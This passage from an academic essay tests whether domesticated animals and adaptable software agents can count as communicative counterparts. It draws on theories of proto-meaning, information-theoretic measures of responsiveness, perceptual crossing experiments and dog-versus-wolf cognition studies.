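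The words "without awareness" cause more difficulty. Before each move, the chess computer Deep Blue compared a vast number of possible continuations. A typical text-producing program assigns a probability to every possible next word and then selects one. If having the alternatives available for comparison counts as awareness, these programs have full meaning and the dog has only proto-meaning, which is not what Lorentzen's asymmetry suggests. But if awareness means consciousness, nobody can tell from the exchange alone whether the program contributes full meaning or proto-meaning.

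### The "cosmic sociology" proposal

Labraña and Billi keep Luhmann's concept of meaning but replace his restriction to humans with two minimum requirements for taking part in communication. A participant must have access to meaning and must share a medium with the others. This makes four conditions, because each requirement has a material side, which provides enough variety for there to be something to communicate, and a semiotic side, which reduces that variety to something others can process.

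Access to meaning requires a non-trivial system that integrates its information, which Labraña and Billi equate with consciousness. It also requires "semantics", by which they mean a stock of stable concepts that the system can apply on different occasions. A shared medium requires a physical channel, such as sound, and a language that both sides use in that channel. The language need not be spoken. Braille works by touch, and people have also used flags and smoke signals.

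All four conditions come in degrees, so Labraña and Billi replace the single boundary of society with overlapping "spheres" of what each participant can communicate. Two people with no common language can still form an elementary social system. A person and a pet can also communicate, but only in a very limited way. Labraña and Billi mention that the Palo Alto school, a group of communication researchers in California, observed that animals lack an equivalent of the word "not". For example, Rex can tell his owner that somebody is at the door, but it is hard to see how he could tell her that nobody is there.

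The proposal also predicts that the more kinds of participant a society includes, the simpler its communications must be, because the participants have less in common. Animals therefore take part at most in the simplest systems of human society, which are interactions. This is close to what Teubner needs, since his limit concerns successful interaction, not membership in a parliament.

Under this proposal, Rex's bark qualifies, though he has only partial access to meaning. Vervets and bees may communicate with their own kind, but they share much less of a medium with people. Labraña and Billi also exclude creatures whose nervous systems are not sufficiently developed, which may also rule out the bee, but they don't specify how much development is sufficient. The thermostat does not qualify because it is inanimate.

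The text-producing program shares a language with the customer and has plenty of concepts in the form that a letter requires, so it meets the conditions that Rex struggles to meet, but it is unclear whether it is conscious. Labraña and Billi exclude inanimate things but elsewhere leave room for intelligent machines, and these positions are hard to reconcile. They take their idea of integration from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. In 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch argued that a conventional digital computer would experience almost nothing, whatever program it ran. Anyone who accepts this argument has to remove software agents from Teubner's list.

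The proposal is therefore too restrictive for Teubner's purposes. It makes participation depend on consciousness, although his account of persons is meant to work without analysing what goes on inside them. The requirement of a shared medium is more useful to him because it distinguishes Rex and his owner, who share one, from the bee and the beekeeper, who do not.

### Signals that exist to inform

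Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with animal signals. They want a definition of communication that includes a monkey's alarm call but excludes a rain cloud. In *What is Animal Communication?*, Palazzolo (2026) examines three common definitions and finds that none covers both animals and humans satisfactorily.

Biological accounts define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of others, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receivers' response also evolved. This definition fits the calls of vervets and those of macaques, which remain typical of their species even when Japanese and rhesus macaques grow up together. But it excludes most human language, because people learn their words, and it excludes gestures made up on the spot.

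Informational accounts require only that a sign correlates with something and so makes it seem more probable to a receiver. By that standard, black clouds communicate rain, and a rising river communicates that it has rained in the hills. This is far too broad, and proto-meaning should exclude such cases.

The third approach comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker communicates when she intends to produce an effect in somebody and intends that person to recognise her intention. An involuntary groan of pain does not meet these conditions. Neither does a customer quietly putting his empty cup where the waiter will see it, because he does not make his intention plain. Most researchers doubt that animals have such intentions about intentions. Grice's conditions may describe what the human contributes, but they are too demanding for proto-meaning.

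Palazzolo finds two accounts that do better. Ruth Millikan defines an intentional sign as one that a biological system produces for the purpose of giving a cooperating interpreter information about some state of affairs. The purpose is the effect that explains why signs of this kind exist and continue to occur, and it does not require a plan. A hen's food call, for example, persists because chicks that hear it find food, which benefits both the hen and the chicks. Mitchell Green's "organic meaning" is also a designed transfer of information, but it does not require the two sides to cooperate. His account therefore better suits bargaining, where one party may gain at the other's expense.

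For both Millikan and Green, the design can come from natural selection, learning or somebody's intention. We could therefore say that a signal has proto-meaning when it exists because it informs others, whatever its producer understands. This gives a reason to treat Rex's bark differently from his panting. If he keeps barking at the door because barking brings his owner, the bark has the function of informing her. His panting has no such function, because he pants to cool down. The vervet's call and the bee's dance also qualify, because they evolved to inform others.

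Palazzolo does not discuss machines, but *The Cognitive Philosophy of Communication* (2020) extends the same idea to them by letting engineers take the place of evolution. A red light that warns of a low battery is communicative if somebody designed it to give that warning. By this standard, the thermostat's click is not a signal, because it is a by-product of the switch, but a light on the casing designed to show when the heating is on would be. The program's reply to the customer also counts if the engineers' purposes are enough. Because Millikan's definition refers to biological systems, the reply might instead have to count as a sign that people produce through the program.

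Neither the indicator light nor the thermostat behind it is a plausible counterpart. Palazzolo points out that plants, bacteria and cells can also produce signals designed to inform, so a flower whose colour attracts bees would contribute proto-meaning. This does not count against her project, which seeks the most general concept that covers both animals and humans, and she recommends a narrower one for explaining how language evolved. But it means that function alone cannot limit the class of counterparts. A signal can have a function even if its producer takes in nothing from the receiver, as with the peacock's tail, which stays the same whatever the peahen does.

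### Meaning by degrees

Someone might object that we shouldn't look for a separate ingredient called proto-meaning. In *A multifaceted framework to establish the presence of meaning in non-human communication*, Amphaeris, Blumstein and colleagues (2023) treat meaning as one phenomenon with three facets. They adapt these from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished the words a speaker utters, what the speaker does in uttering them, and the effects of the utterance.

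Their example is a dog that growls while holding out a toy. The signal facet is the growl, which on the surface is a threat. The interactant facet covers the context and the participants' motives and inferences, and here the toy suggests that the growl is an invitation to play. The resultant facet is the outcome, such as a game. Different species may show these facets to different extents, so the authors reject a simple division between creatures with and without meaning. Proto-meaning would be whatever lies towards the lower end of the scale.

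The vervet does well on this scale. Its leopard call goes with a particular danger, and the response depends on the situation: a monkey on the ground may run up a tree, while one already in a tree may climb higher or look about. The bee's dance is informative and effective, but there is less reason to think that bees make inferences about one another. Rex's bark shows all three facets to some extent. The thermostat produces a signal of sorts and has an effect, but it has no motives and makes no inferences. The framework is for animals, and applying it to the program would depend on the interactant facet, which is disputed.

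Amphaeris and colleagues also report abilities in wild animals that make Teubner's restriction look odd. Putty-nosed monkeys use two calls, "pyow" and "hack", separately for dangers such as predators. But a short sequence of pyows followed by hacks gets the group to move on, much as "kick the bucket" means something that neither "kick" nor "bucket" does. Fork-tailed drongos, African birds, give false alarm calls to scare other animals away from food, which they then steal. If meaning comes in degrees, a drongo may well have more of it than a sheep.

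The graded account's chief weakness as a criterion is that it does not specify how much meaning is enough. *The Cognitive Philosophy of Communication* also describes a gradient, but divides it into reflexive and reflective communication according to the kinds of memory involved. Reflexive communication includes innate signals, such as the scent trails ants lay by simple rules, and fairly inflexible learned habits. Reflective communication draws on working memory and memories of particular events, which support planning and language.

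Equating proto-meaning with reflexive communication would admit the ants. Requiring signals to be learned would exclude them, and perhaps also the bees and vervets, to the extent that they inherit the form of their signals. It would still admit Rex, who has learned that barking brings someone to the door. But learning is also common among wild animals, so this criterion would still not separate them from domesticated ones.

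### How close the readings come to Teubner's classes

The table gives the verdicts. In the Luhmann row, the selecting system must be non-trivial, because otherwise the river would qualify under that reading.

| Proto-meaning as | Dog's bark | Vervet alarm call | Honeybee dance | Thermostat | Text-producing program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture without symbol (Mead) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if machines count | Only if machines count |
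| Selection without awareness of the horizon (Luhmann) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, or full meaning |
| Access to meaning and a shared medium (Labraña and Billi) | Yes, limited | Mainly among vervets | Doubtful, and only among bees | No | Unclear |
| Signal with an informing function (Millikan and Green) | Yes, if it persists because it informs | Yes | Yes | Click no, indicator light yes | Yes, if engineers' design counts |
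| Some degree of meaning (Amphaeris and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Disputed |

None of the readings yields Teubner's two classes. Under most of them, the vervet qualifies on the same grounds as the dog, because the test is what kind of signal an animal gives, regardless of whom it is meant for. Teubner's claim, however, is about exchanges between non-humans and people. A villager who hears a vervet's leopard call and brings the children indoors has learned something from it, but the call was meant for other vervets. Rex, by contrast, barks to his owner, and she can answer him.

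The best reconstruction therefore combines two of the readings. It treats proto-meaning as selection by a non-trivial system and adds Labraña and Billi's requirement of a medium shared with people, but drops their requirement of consciousness. Rex, the purchasing agent and the text-producing program then qualify, while the river, the simple thermostat and the dancing bee do not. The asymmetry remains, because the human can consider what the other might have contributed instead, and the dog, at least, probably cannot.

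Even as reconstructed here, Labraña and Billi's condition does not justify limiting the candidates to domesticated animals. It requires an animal to share a medium with people, which explains why many domesticated animals are good candidates, but breeding is only one way for a shared medium to develop. The honeyguide, a wild African bird that leads people to bees' nests, appears to share one too.

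The criterion does not justify "adaptable" either. A lift is a non-trivial machine, because the button for the third floor sends it up or down depending on where it is. Its buttons, lights and bell also give it a shared medium with its passengers. But it learns nothing from them, and few passengers would regard it as the other party in an exchange.

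## Responsiveness and adaptability as criteria

The lift is not a counterpart, perhaps because it lacks responsiveness, adaptability or both. Each involves more than reacting, which is changing because something has happened, as a river does after rain.

An agent responds when its action depends on another's particular move but is not determined by that move alone. When a dog's owner calls him, he comes because she called, but he could have kept sniffing the hedge. An agent adapts when it changes how it responds because of earlier exchanges. If the owner keeps calling the dog only to put him on the lead, and he begins to hang back when he hears his name, he has adapted.

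Responsiveness and adaptability can occur separately. A chess program that starts every game from the same settings responds to each of its opponent's moves, but a trick that beats it once may well work again. Wearing a new leather boot changes how it reacts to pressure, so it fits better each week, but it would not ordinarily be said to respond to the foot.

Teubner does not separate responsiveness from adaptability. He writes of the "answers" people receive from animals and software agents, and he calls the agents "adaptable", but he never makes responsiveness a test of its own. Others do, under different names: Baecker speaks of recursivity, and Banks and de Graaf (2020), in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, of interactivity. Azeb Amha and colleagues, in *Reimagining language*, think that people dealing with animals rely on the interactive core of their own language ability,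 which is the ordering of turns. They make nearly the opposite point about the large language models of 2023, whose surplus of passable prose, they say, obscured a lack of "true interactivity".

### Measuring how far a reply depends on a move

Information theory can measure both halves of the definition of responding. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that Rex's owner calls "come" or "stay" at random, each half of the time, and that Rex either comes or stays. Before she calls, an onlooker guessing what he will do is as uncertain as someone guessing the toss of a fair coin, which is one bit of uncertainty. Hearing the call may reduce this uncertainty. The size of the reduction, called mutual information, measures how much the reply depends on the move.

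A light switch that always works gives 1 bit of dependence and leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, because anyone who knows the position of the switch knows whether the lamp is on. If the owner tosses a coin after each call, the call gives no help in predicting how the coin will land, so the dependence is 0 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. Now let Rex give the fitting reply 90% of the time, whichever call he hears. The remaining uncertainty is

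−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

and the dependence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Of the three, only Rex's reply depends on the move while leaving something open.

These two numbers are not enough to identify a counterpart. A worn garden-gate lever also scores 0.53 and 0.47 if pushing it up should open the gate, pulling it down should close it, and the gate ends up in the wrong position one time in ten. Yet nobody takes the gate's failure to open as a refusal. The remaining uncertainty also depends on who is guessing. A mechanic who can see the rust may predict the lever perfectly, and a programmer who can read the purchasing agent's code may predict its bids.

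Rex and the lever differ in what happens after a mistake. Suppose Rex's owner calls "come", he stays, and she says "no". He looks at her, gets up and comes. The lever will probably work on a second try too, but only because it works nine times out of ten, whether or not anyone says "no" to it.

The same calculation applies to this second step. Suppose Rex's owner says "no" after a random half of his mistakes and stays silent after the rest, and that he switches to the fitting reply 80% of the time when she objects and 10% of the time when she doesn't. The mutual information between her objection and his correction is then about 0.40 bits, compared with zero for the lever.

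| | Dependence on the move | Remaining uncertainty | Dependence of correction on an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | No errors to correct |
| Coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Rex | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Faulty lever | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

A lift passenger who has pressed the button for the third floor by mistake can press the one for the fourth, and the lift will take her there. But it would have done the same if she had wanted to visit both floors. She can enter a new instruction, but she cannot indicate that the last one was a mistake unless the lift's makers have added a way to cancel.

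When Rex gets up after hearing "no", he repairs that exchange. He has adapted only if he also responds differently later, for example by making the mistake less often the following week.

### Baecker's conditions

Baecker (2011) arrives at error correction by asking what any useful concept of communication must contain. He names three features, selectivity, recursivity and closure, and then asks what enables human beings to take part in communication.

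Selectivity is Shannon's point that a message informs only in relation to its alternatives. Baecker adds that a participant must be able to compare the message with those alternatives, and that anything can do this if it can "do statistics" and revise its expectations from experience. This supplies an argument, missing from Teubner's lecture, for why agents must be "adaptable". A seller learns something from a low bid because he expected a higher one, and he will expect less next time. A ticket machine that treats every passenger the same way has no expectations that a passenger could confirm or contradict.

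The worked example above is too simple by this standard, because it lists all the possible moves in advance. Shannon, as an engineer, also defined the set of possible messages in advance, but in Baecker's view communication itself constructs that set. If the seller, stuck at 42 euros a case, offers free delivery instead of a lower price, he adds a move that was not on the list. Replying to that offer is a harder test for the purchasing agent than comparing prices.

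Recursivity has three parts. The first is that messages refer to earlier and later messages, so something said in isolation is not a message. For example, "forty" is an offer only if somebody has named a price or will name one.

The second part concerns the participants, each of whom has to realise that the exchange also depends on others. Nobody can observe this realisation directly, so Baecker takes his evidence for it from a 1951 book by the psychiatrist Jurgen Ruesch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. They proposed error correction as the sign of communication. Participants make mistakes, others point these out, and the participants correct them *because* others have done so. Rex getting up after "no" fits this description, but the lever working on the second attempt does not.

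Baecker treats error correction as evidence of mutual awareness, which I think goes too far. Two computers exchanging a file can correct errors together. If a block of data arrives damaged, the receiver requests it again and the sender resends it, but few people would say either is aware of the other. Language models also revise answers when users object. Baecker allows that engineers might find mutual error correction relatively easy to build, and says the next step would be to enable machines to deal with ignorance.

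He takes this further requirement from Luhmann, who thought computers unlikely to meet it. People communicate because someone doesn't know something, or sometimes because they want to keep the other party from finding it out. A software purchasing agent does the latter when it conceals the highest price it will pay, though its designers may have made that decision.

The third part of recursivity, which comes from Mead, is that a participant's own messages must also affect the participant. Rex has trouble meeting this condition for the same reason his bark is a gesture and not yet a symbol.

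Closure means that only communication can continue communication, so neither human beings nor dogs are components of it. Baecker can therefore ask which qualities enable humans to take part in communication, and whether anything else has them. The qualities he names are independence, self-reference and complexity.

Besides having its own memories and expectations, an independent participant is free to leave at any moment. Communication tries to win participants over, but it has to presuppose that they could leave. Baecker holds that communication has ended where there is only force. Rex is therefore a participant when his owner calls him, but not when she drags him home by the lead. The faulty lever is not independent, because its 0.47 bits of uncertainty come from wear and it cannot leave.

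A participant must also be able to refer to itself as distinct from the exchange, or nobody could attribute to it a decision about how and when to take part. Baecker observes that human beings need their bodies for this as well as their consciousness, because they know from their bodies where they begin and end. Rex has a body too, while a purchasing agent has at most a record of which offers it made.

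Finally, participants are complex, which for Baecker means that others cannot fully understand them and can only exercise control. He takes this unusual sense of "control" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The seller cannot steer the agent, but he can use what he remembers of the exchange so far to steer his own part in it, so on this view he can deal with the agent without understanding it.

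Baecker suspects that the three qualities may turn out to be one. Little would be lost if they did, because independence is the quality that most clearly distinguishes responding from reacting. It is also the hardest to establish for a program. The purchasing agent can break off a negotiation, but it may do so because a firm has instructed it never to go above 40 euros, in which case the freedom to leave belongs to the firm. Baecker does not decide such cases. In 2011 he thought that the time for computers to take part in communication had probably not yet come, and he left it to experts in theology, ethology and artificial intelligence to propose candidates among spirits, animals and machines.

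### A model that ignores what kind of agent is taking part

Banks and de Graaf require much less of a communicative counterpart. They start from the transmission model of communication, in which a source encodes a message and sends it through a channel to a receiver, who decodes it. Communication researchers usually treat people as sources and receivers and machines as channels. Banks and de Graaf propose an "agent-agnostic" version that assigns each role to whoever or whatever performs its function.

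Their example is an internet-connected toothbrush. On the usual view, it is a channel that carries data about someone's brushing to an app. But when the software makes the brush beep as a reminder, the software is the sender, the brush is the channel and the person is the receiver.

Agency, interactivity and influence make something a candidate for these roles. Agency is the capacity to make a difference through action, and influence is the potential to affect the other party. Both definitions are very broad. Banks and de Graaf follow Latour in saying that a speed bump has agency, since it makes drivers slow down. Jansen's complaint about the Montreal School, that too many things make a difference, also applies here.

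Interactivity is a more selective criterion. They define it as a serial exchange of information in which each transmission is contingent on the one before. "Contingent on" here means dependent on, whereas in Luhmann's theory something is contingent if it could have turned out otherwise. The worked example had separate measures for the reply's dependence and the uncertainty that remained. A response requires both, but this definition mentions only dependence, so the light switch would fully satisfy it.

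When a game controller vibrates in response to a button press, Banks and de Graaf count the vibration as a message. They anticipate the objection that the controller merely reacts, and reply that this judges a machine by human standards. They argue that someone who is pushed and shouts "ouch" produces a message in the same way.

Comparing a game controller's vibration to the "ouch" of someone who has been pushed weakens the case for treating the controller as a communicative counterpart. An "ouch" that escapes someone is close to the involuntary groan that Grice's account of communication excludes. The person is a counterpart because she can also respond in other ways, such as asking what the push was for or accepting an apology. Her next remark will depend on whether the apology comes, whereas the controller will vibrate whatever the player says.

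This criticism is fair only if one wants a limit. Banks and de Graaf want to stop researchers from overlooking what machines do in communication, and they leave the kinds and degrees of each function to later work. Their model is good for collecting candidates but not for choosing among them.

### The perceptual crossing experiment

Under all these criteria, responsiveness is a property of a party. But an observer recognises it only from how one party's moves follow another's, so it might instead be a property of the exchange. Psychologists have found a way to study this question in laboratory experiments where both parties are people.

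The idea came from research on infants. According to *PCE simulation toolkit*, a paper on software for simulating such experiments, Murray and Trevarthen showed infants their mothers on a screen, either live or in a recording of an earlier interaction. The recording distressed the infants. It showed their mothers' real behaviour, but that behaviour was not a response to what the infants were doing. Giving a seller the bids that a purchasing agent made in another negotiation would be the same kind of test.

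Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, reduced such an encounter to a very simple form. As Lenay and Stewart (2012) describe in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each used a computer mouse to move a small sensor left and right along an invisible line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the sensor touched something, the participant felt a touch on a finger of the other hand. The touch was either on or off and felt the same for every object.

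Each participant could find three things: the partner's sensor, a fixed object of the same width, and a "mobile lure". When the two sensors met, both people felt it. The researchers attached the lure to the partner's sensor at a distance of 50 pixels, so that it copied every movement the partner made. The lure moved exactly like a person but could not respond, because the partner felt nothing when a participant touched it.

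The participants knew there would be a fixed object, a moving object and a partner, but not how the moving object worked. They had to click whenever they thought they had met the partner. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, a later paper in the same line of research, reports that the original experiment had three five-minute sessions.

| | Partner | Mobile lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
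| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of touches felt | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks followed contact with the partner, but only because the participants touched the partner more often. They were no more likely to click after touching the partner than after touching the lure (bottom row), so the two-thirds figure is not evidence that they recognised each other.

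Lenay and Stewart explain this by the participants' shared habit of reversing direction after a touch to find the object again. When two sensors met, both people felt the touch and turned back, so they kept meeting. When someone met the lure, only that person turned back. The partner, having felt nothing, moved on, and so did the lure. Lenay and Stewart write that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds".

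Participants clicked when something kept touching them but they couldn't pin down where it was. They rarely clicked after only a few touches, or after many touches from something they could tell was fixed. Lenay and Stewart conclude that people recognise another subject as something that stays present but is hard to determine precisely. This combination resembles the dependence and remaining uncertainty in the worked example, and it can mislead people in the same way. A lure that happened to stay near a participant because the partner was exploring something 50 pixels away was just as likely to attract a click.

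### Does responsiveness belong to the party or to the exchange?

Some theorists concluded from the 2009 results that interaction can be part of recognising another person, not merely an aid to it. Michael and Overgaard (2012), in *Interaction and social cognition*, argue instead that interaction is scaffolding, which makes each participant's task easier but leaves each to make the judgement alone. Auvray and Rohde (2012), in *Perceptual crossing*, defend the importance of live interaction, which they say involves processes that are more than the sum of what the individuals can do.

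The critics have a good case about the 2009 experiment. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, acknowledge that a machine clicking at regular or random intervals would have achieved much the same result, because the partners spent so much time in contact. Their interaction brought the two people together, but it did not give either of them any demonstrable awareness of which object was the other person.

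Lenay and Stewart tried to supply the missing awareness in a second experiment with twenty people. Each kind of object now made its own sound when touched, either a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell, and the participants had to work out which sound belonged to the partner. They got all three right in 65% of cases in the first session and 85% in the fourth. But as Froese and colleagues point out, the sounds meant that a participant could notice which of the two moving things turned up more often and conclude that it was the partner.

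Froese and colleagues therefore removed the sounds and changed the task. They told 17 pairs to play as teams and help each other, with a point for each correct click and a point off for each wrong one. Each player could click once in each of fifteen one-minute trials, and nobody learned during the experiment whether a click had been right. Median accuracy was 92%. More importantly, the chance that a player would click after a contact was 1.17% for the partner, 0.65% for the lure and 0.20% for the fixed object. Unlike the participants in 2009, these players were nearly twice as likely to click after touching the partner as after touching the lure, which only moved like a partner.

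The players also tended to succeed together. Both clicked correctly in 131 trials, and only one did in 76. When both succeeded, their clicks often came within two seconds of each other, although neither could sense the other's click. Before these joint successes, the players had taken turns more, one moving while the other kept still, than before clicks that only one of them got right. They also reported a clearer experience of the partner, with an average rating of 3.11 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.75 when only one was right. Players whose partner did not match their correct click reported no clearer an experience than players who clicked wrongly. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, which reports a later version of the experiment, also links the clarity of the experience to mutual recognition rather than to one player's recognition of the other.

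A determined critic could still describe the turn-taking as very good scaffolding. But both sides can agree that being able to respond depends on something in the party, and this matters more for the question of counterparts. The partner has a sensor and the lure does not, and without the sensor the back-and-forth would not happen. Still, I cannot tell from a party's movements alone whether it is responding to *me*, because the lure copies the partner's movements perfectly. I can find out only by doing something and seeing what difference it makes. Teubner's phrase about non-humans to which people can "ascribe" a capacity leaves out this test, and 23% of the clicks in the 2009 experiment show how easily people ascribe the capacity to the wrong thing.

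The participants were all human, so the experiments do not show that an animal or a program could take the partner's place. They do suggest that very little is needed to keep an exchange going. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka modelled the original set-up with simulated agents in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, and Froese and colleagues cite agent-based models as part of the evidence that the stability of mutual contact explains the original result. If that explanation is right, a short program that reversed direction at every touch would presumably have kept a participant in 2009 interacting about as well as a person did.

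Such a program would respond to touch in a minimal sense, but it would not adapt. It would probably do worse in the cooperative version, where partners had to develop a pattern of turn-taking that nobody had taught them, by each adjusting to what the other had just done. This need for mutual adjustment is a better reason for requiring adaptability than Teubner's remark that a learning program can send messages nobody contemplated, because it concerns what the other party experiences.

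Adaptability does not require much memory. A man with amnesia who forgets every conversation within an hour is still someone to talk to, because he can take back a remark when his visitor objects to it and avoid the subject for the rest of the visit. He adapts within a conversation, though not between conversations. A software purchasing agent that starts afresh with every seller could qualify in the same way if it changes its approach during the negotiation. A tram ticket machine would not, because it responds to a passenger's fifth attempt exactly as it did to the first.

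## Domesticated animals as counterparts

Teubner admits only domesticated animals, although a raven or a wolf can presumably change what it does in the middle of an exchange, just as Rex can when his owner objects. If the restriction has a justification, it must lie in domestication itself. The criterion cannot be simply being an animal, since an earthworm is as much an animal as a dog, or intelligence, since a raven is probably cleverer than a sheep.

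Domestication changes a population genetically over generations. Scientific American's *Dogs, But Not Wolves, Use Humans As Tools* distinguishes it from habituation, which depends on an individual's experience. A hand-raised wolf may be tame and affectionate without being domesticated, and a stray dog that bites everyone is still domesticated.

Three reasons might justify limiting animal counterparts to domesticated species. People may have bred domesticated animals, deliberately or not, for attention to human signals. Domesticated species also share a long history with people, during which both sides could develop ways of dealing with each other. Finally, many domesticated animals live with the same people for years, so each side learns what to expect of the other.

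These reasons lead to different predictions. If breeding is decisive, dogs should do better with human signals than wolves raised the same way. If shared history is decisive, a wild species with such a history should do well too. If dealings with particular people are decisive, a hand-raised wolf could be a counterpart, and a domesticated animal that nobody deals with would not be one.

### Breeding and attention to human signals

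Most of the evidence on breeding comes from the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two containers without letting the animal see which, then points or looks at the right one. To use the hint, the animal has to treat the experimenter's gesture or gaze as a guide to where the food is.

In 2002 the anthropologist Brian Hare and colleagues gave this task to dogs, chimpanzees and wolves. For the chimpanzees and one group of dogs, the experimenter reached towards the right container, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine of 11 dogs used the hint, but only two of 11 chimpanzees did. The team then tested seven other dogs and seven wolves, all raised with people. Depending on the trial, the experimenter looked, pointed and tapped, looked and pointed, or only pointed. Every dog beat chance on at least one cue. No individual wolf beat chance on any cue, although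 the wolves as a group did when the experimenter looked and pointed.

When the animals could see where the food went and only had to remember it, five wolves did as well as five dogs, which suggests that the wolves were not simply bad at finding food in front of people. The dogs also seemed to need little experience of people. Among 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks, those from a kennel, which saw people for only a few minutes a day, did as well as those that lived with families. Hare and colleagues concluded that dogs had acquired their skill during domestication.

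Seven wolves are a small sample, and later researchers found wolves that did much better. In 2008 the psychologists Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne reported that wolves with extensive human contact followed a point at least as well as pet dogs, while dogs in an animal shelter mostly failed. In *What did domestication do to dogs* (2010), they agree that dogs respond to pointing, gazing and nodding much as a child does. They attribute this largely to each dog's own experience of accepting people as companions when young and then learning that following their movements brings rewards.

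*The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (2017) separated the effects of breeding from those of upbringing by comparing 12 wolves with 14 dogs that lived in packs under the same conditions, and with 12 pet dogs. In some trials, an experimenter got the animal's attention and then looked or pointed at the container that held food. All three groups used these cues about equally well. The wolves did better than the dogs only with physical clues, such as the noise of food in a shaken container.

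Two papers published in 2021 addressed the dispute with experiments on puppies. Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 puppies, about eight weeks old, from an organisation that breeds service dogs. The puppies could already follow a pointing gesture, and genetic differences accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in how well they did so. This figure, the heritability, describes differences within the group tested, not how much of any one puppy's skill comes from genes, and it involves no comparison with wolves. The puppies' very similar upbringings raised the figure, because differences in experience could explain little of the variation.

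*Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021), by Hannah Salomons and colleagues, compares 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. The researchers deliberately gave the wolves far more human contact. People fed the wolf puppies by hand and slept beside them, while most of the dog puppies still lived with their mothers and littermates. Even so, in one gesture test, 17 of 31 dog puppies consistently chose the right bowl, while none of the 26 wolf puppies did. The extra contact did not make up for the difference in breeding, at least at that age.

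Salomons thinks that dogs are born ready to understand that a person may be trying to communicate. In Chambers's article *Dogs tune into people in ways even human-raised wolves don't*, Wynne suggests instead that domestication may have changed dogs' feelings more than their understanding, making them happier near people. Both explanations fit the same scores. On Wynne's explanation, breeding makes a dog willing to stay close to people, which gives it many chances to learn what their movements mean.

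Researchers similarly disagree about why dogs look at people when they are stuck on a task. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues in Budapest let hand-raised dogs and wolves learn to get meat by opening a bin or pulling a rope, then secretly made the task impossible. The dogs looked back at the person behind them sooner and for longer than the wolves did. If this look is a request for help, the dog is contributing something of its own rather than only reacting to a signal. But when Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues ran a similar test in 2017, animals that gave up sooner also looked back sooner, whether they were dogs or wolves, and the wolves kept trying for longer. A dog that looks back may therefore be asking for help, or it may have given up and turned to whatever else interests it most.

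Comparisons with other species show that breeding helps animals respond to humans but is not necessary. According to *Man's Underground Best Friend*, domestic ferrets show some dog-like social skills that their wild relatives lack. *Free-Ranging Dogs Are Capable of Utilizing Complex Human Pointing Cues* lists horses, goats and cats among the animals that respond to human gestures, along with seals, elephants and orangutans, which are not domesticated.

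Even the chimpanzees' failure is in doubt. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) asked 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees to fetch whichever of two visible objects a person pointed to, and only the dogs understood. In *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013) tested other chimpanzees on a similar request and found that their performance varied greatly but rivalled that of pet dogs. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the difference in results to small differences in method and in how researchers choose their animals. A pet volunteered by its owner has usually had a very different life from an ape in a research centre.

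Breeding is therefore a good explanation for why dogs understand human signals so easily at an early age, but it does not justify excluding other animals, because some of them learn the same signals.

### What owners and sociologists observe

Following a pointing gesture also shows only one-way communication, from the person to the animal. Sociologists looked at homes, parks and shelters to see whether animals contribute something that people can respond to.

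Mead's followers, the symbolic interactionists, studied how people create shared meanings by interpreting one another's acts. For most of the twentieth century they largely left animals out, because Mead thought that an animal without language could not see itself from another's perspective. Mohammed's *Animals as Social Subjects* describes the challenge to this view that grew from the 1990s onwards. Clinton Sanders wrote about dogs, Janet and Steven Alger about cats, and Leslie Irvine about the animals in a shelter and the people who visited them.

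Their central claim is that people and pets can jointly define a situation, or settle between them what is going on. Suppose a dog growls and grabs the end of a towel. His owner could take this as an attack or as a game, and the two of them can settle what it is without a word for "game". If she tugs back gently and he lets go, then offers her the towel again, they have settled on a game. If she says "no" in a hard voice and he drops the towel, they have settled on something else.

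Sanders describes how his own dogs prompted him to take them for their walk. In his view they recognised that they could bring something about and took account of how he would see it. The Algers found similar shared routines among cats and their owners. Irvine breaks the animal's side of such relations into four parts, none of which requires language:

- agency, or being the source of one's own actions
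- coherence, or being a distinct body that can tell others apart
- affectivity, or having emotions and moods
- self-history, or continuity between past dealings and present ones

Self-history is the most useful of these here. It turns a series of encounters into a relationship, and it corresponds on the animal's side to the expectations people attach to a name such as Rex. But the other three would include animals that few people would call domesticated or even sociable. Mohammed mentions an octopus in a New Zealand laboratory that evidently could tell one member of staff from her colleagues, because it took a dislike to her and squirted water at her whenever she passed.

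David Goode, who published a book in 2007 about playing ball with his dog Katie, was more cautious about animal minds. He studied in detail who moved, what the other did next, and how a throw or a refusal to give up the ball changed the game. This method suits the question of counterparts better than a search for the dog's feelings, because anyone can observe the order of moves. When Katie keeps the ball, it changes what Goode does next, whether or not she thinks of it as a refusal.

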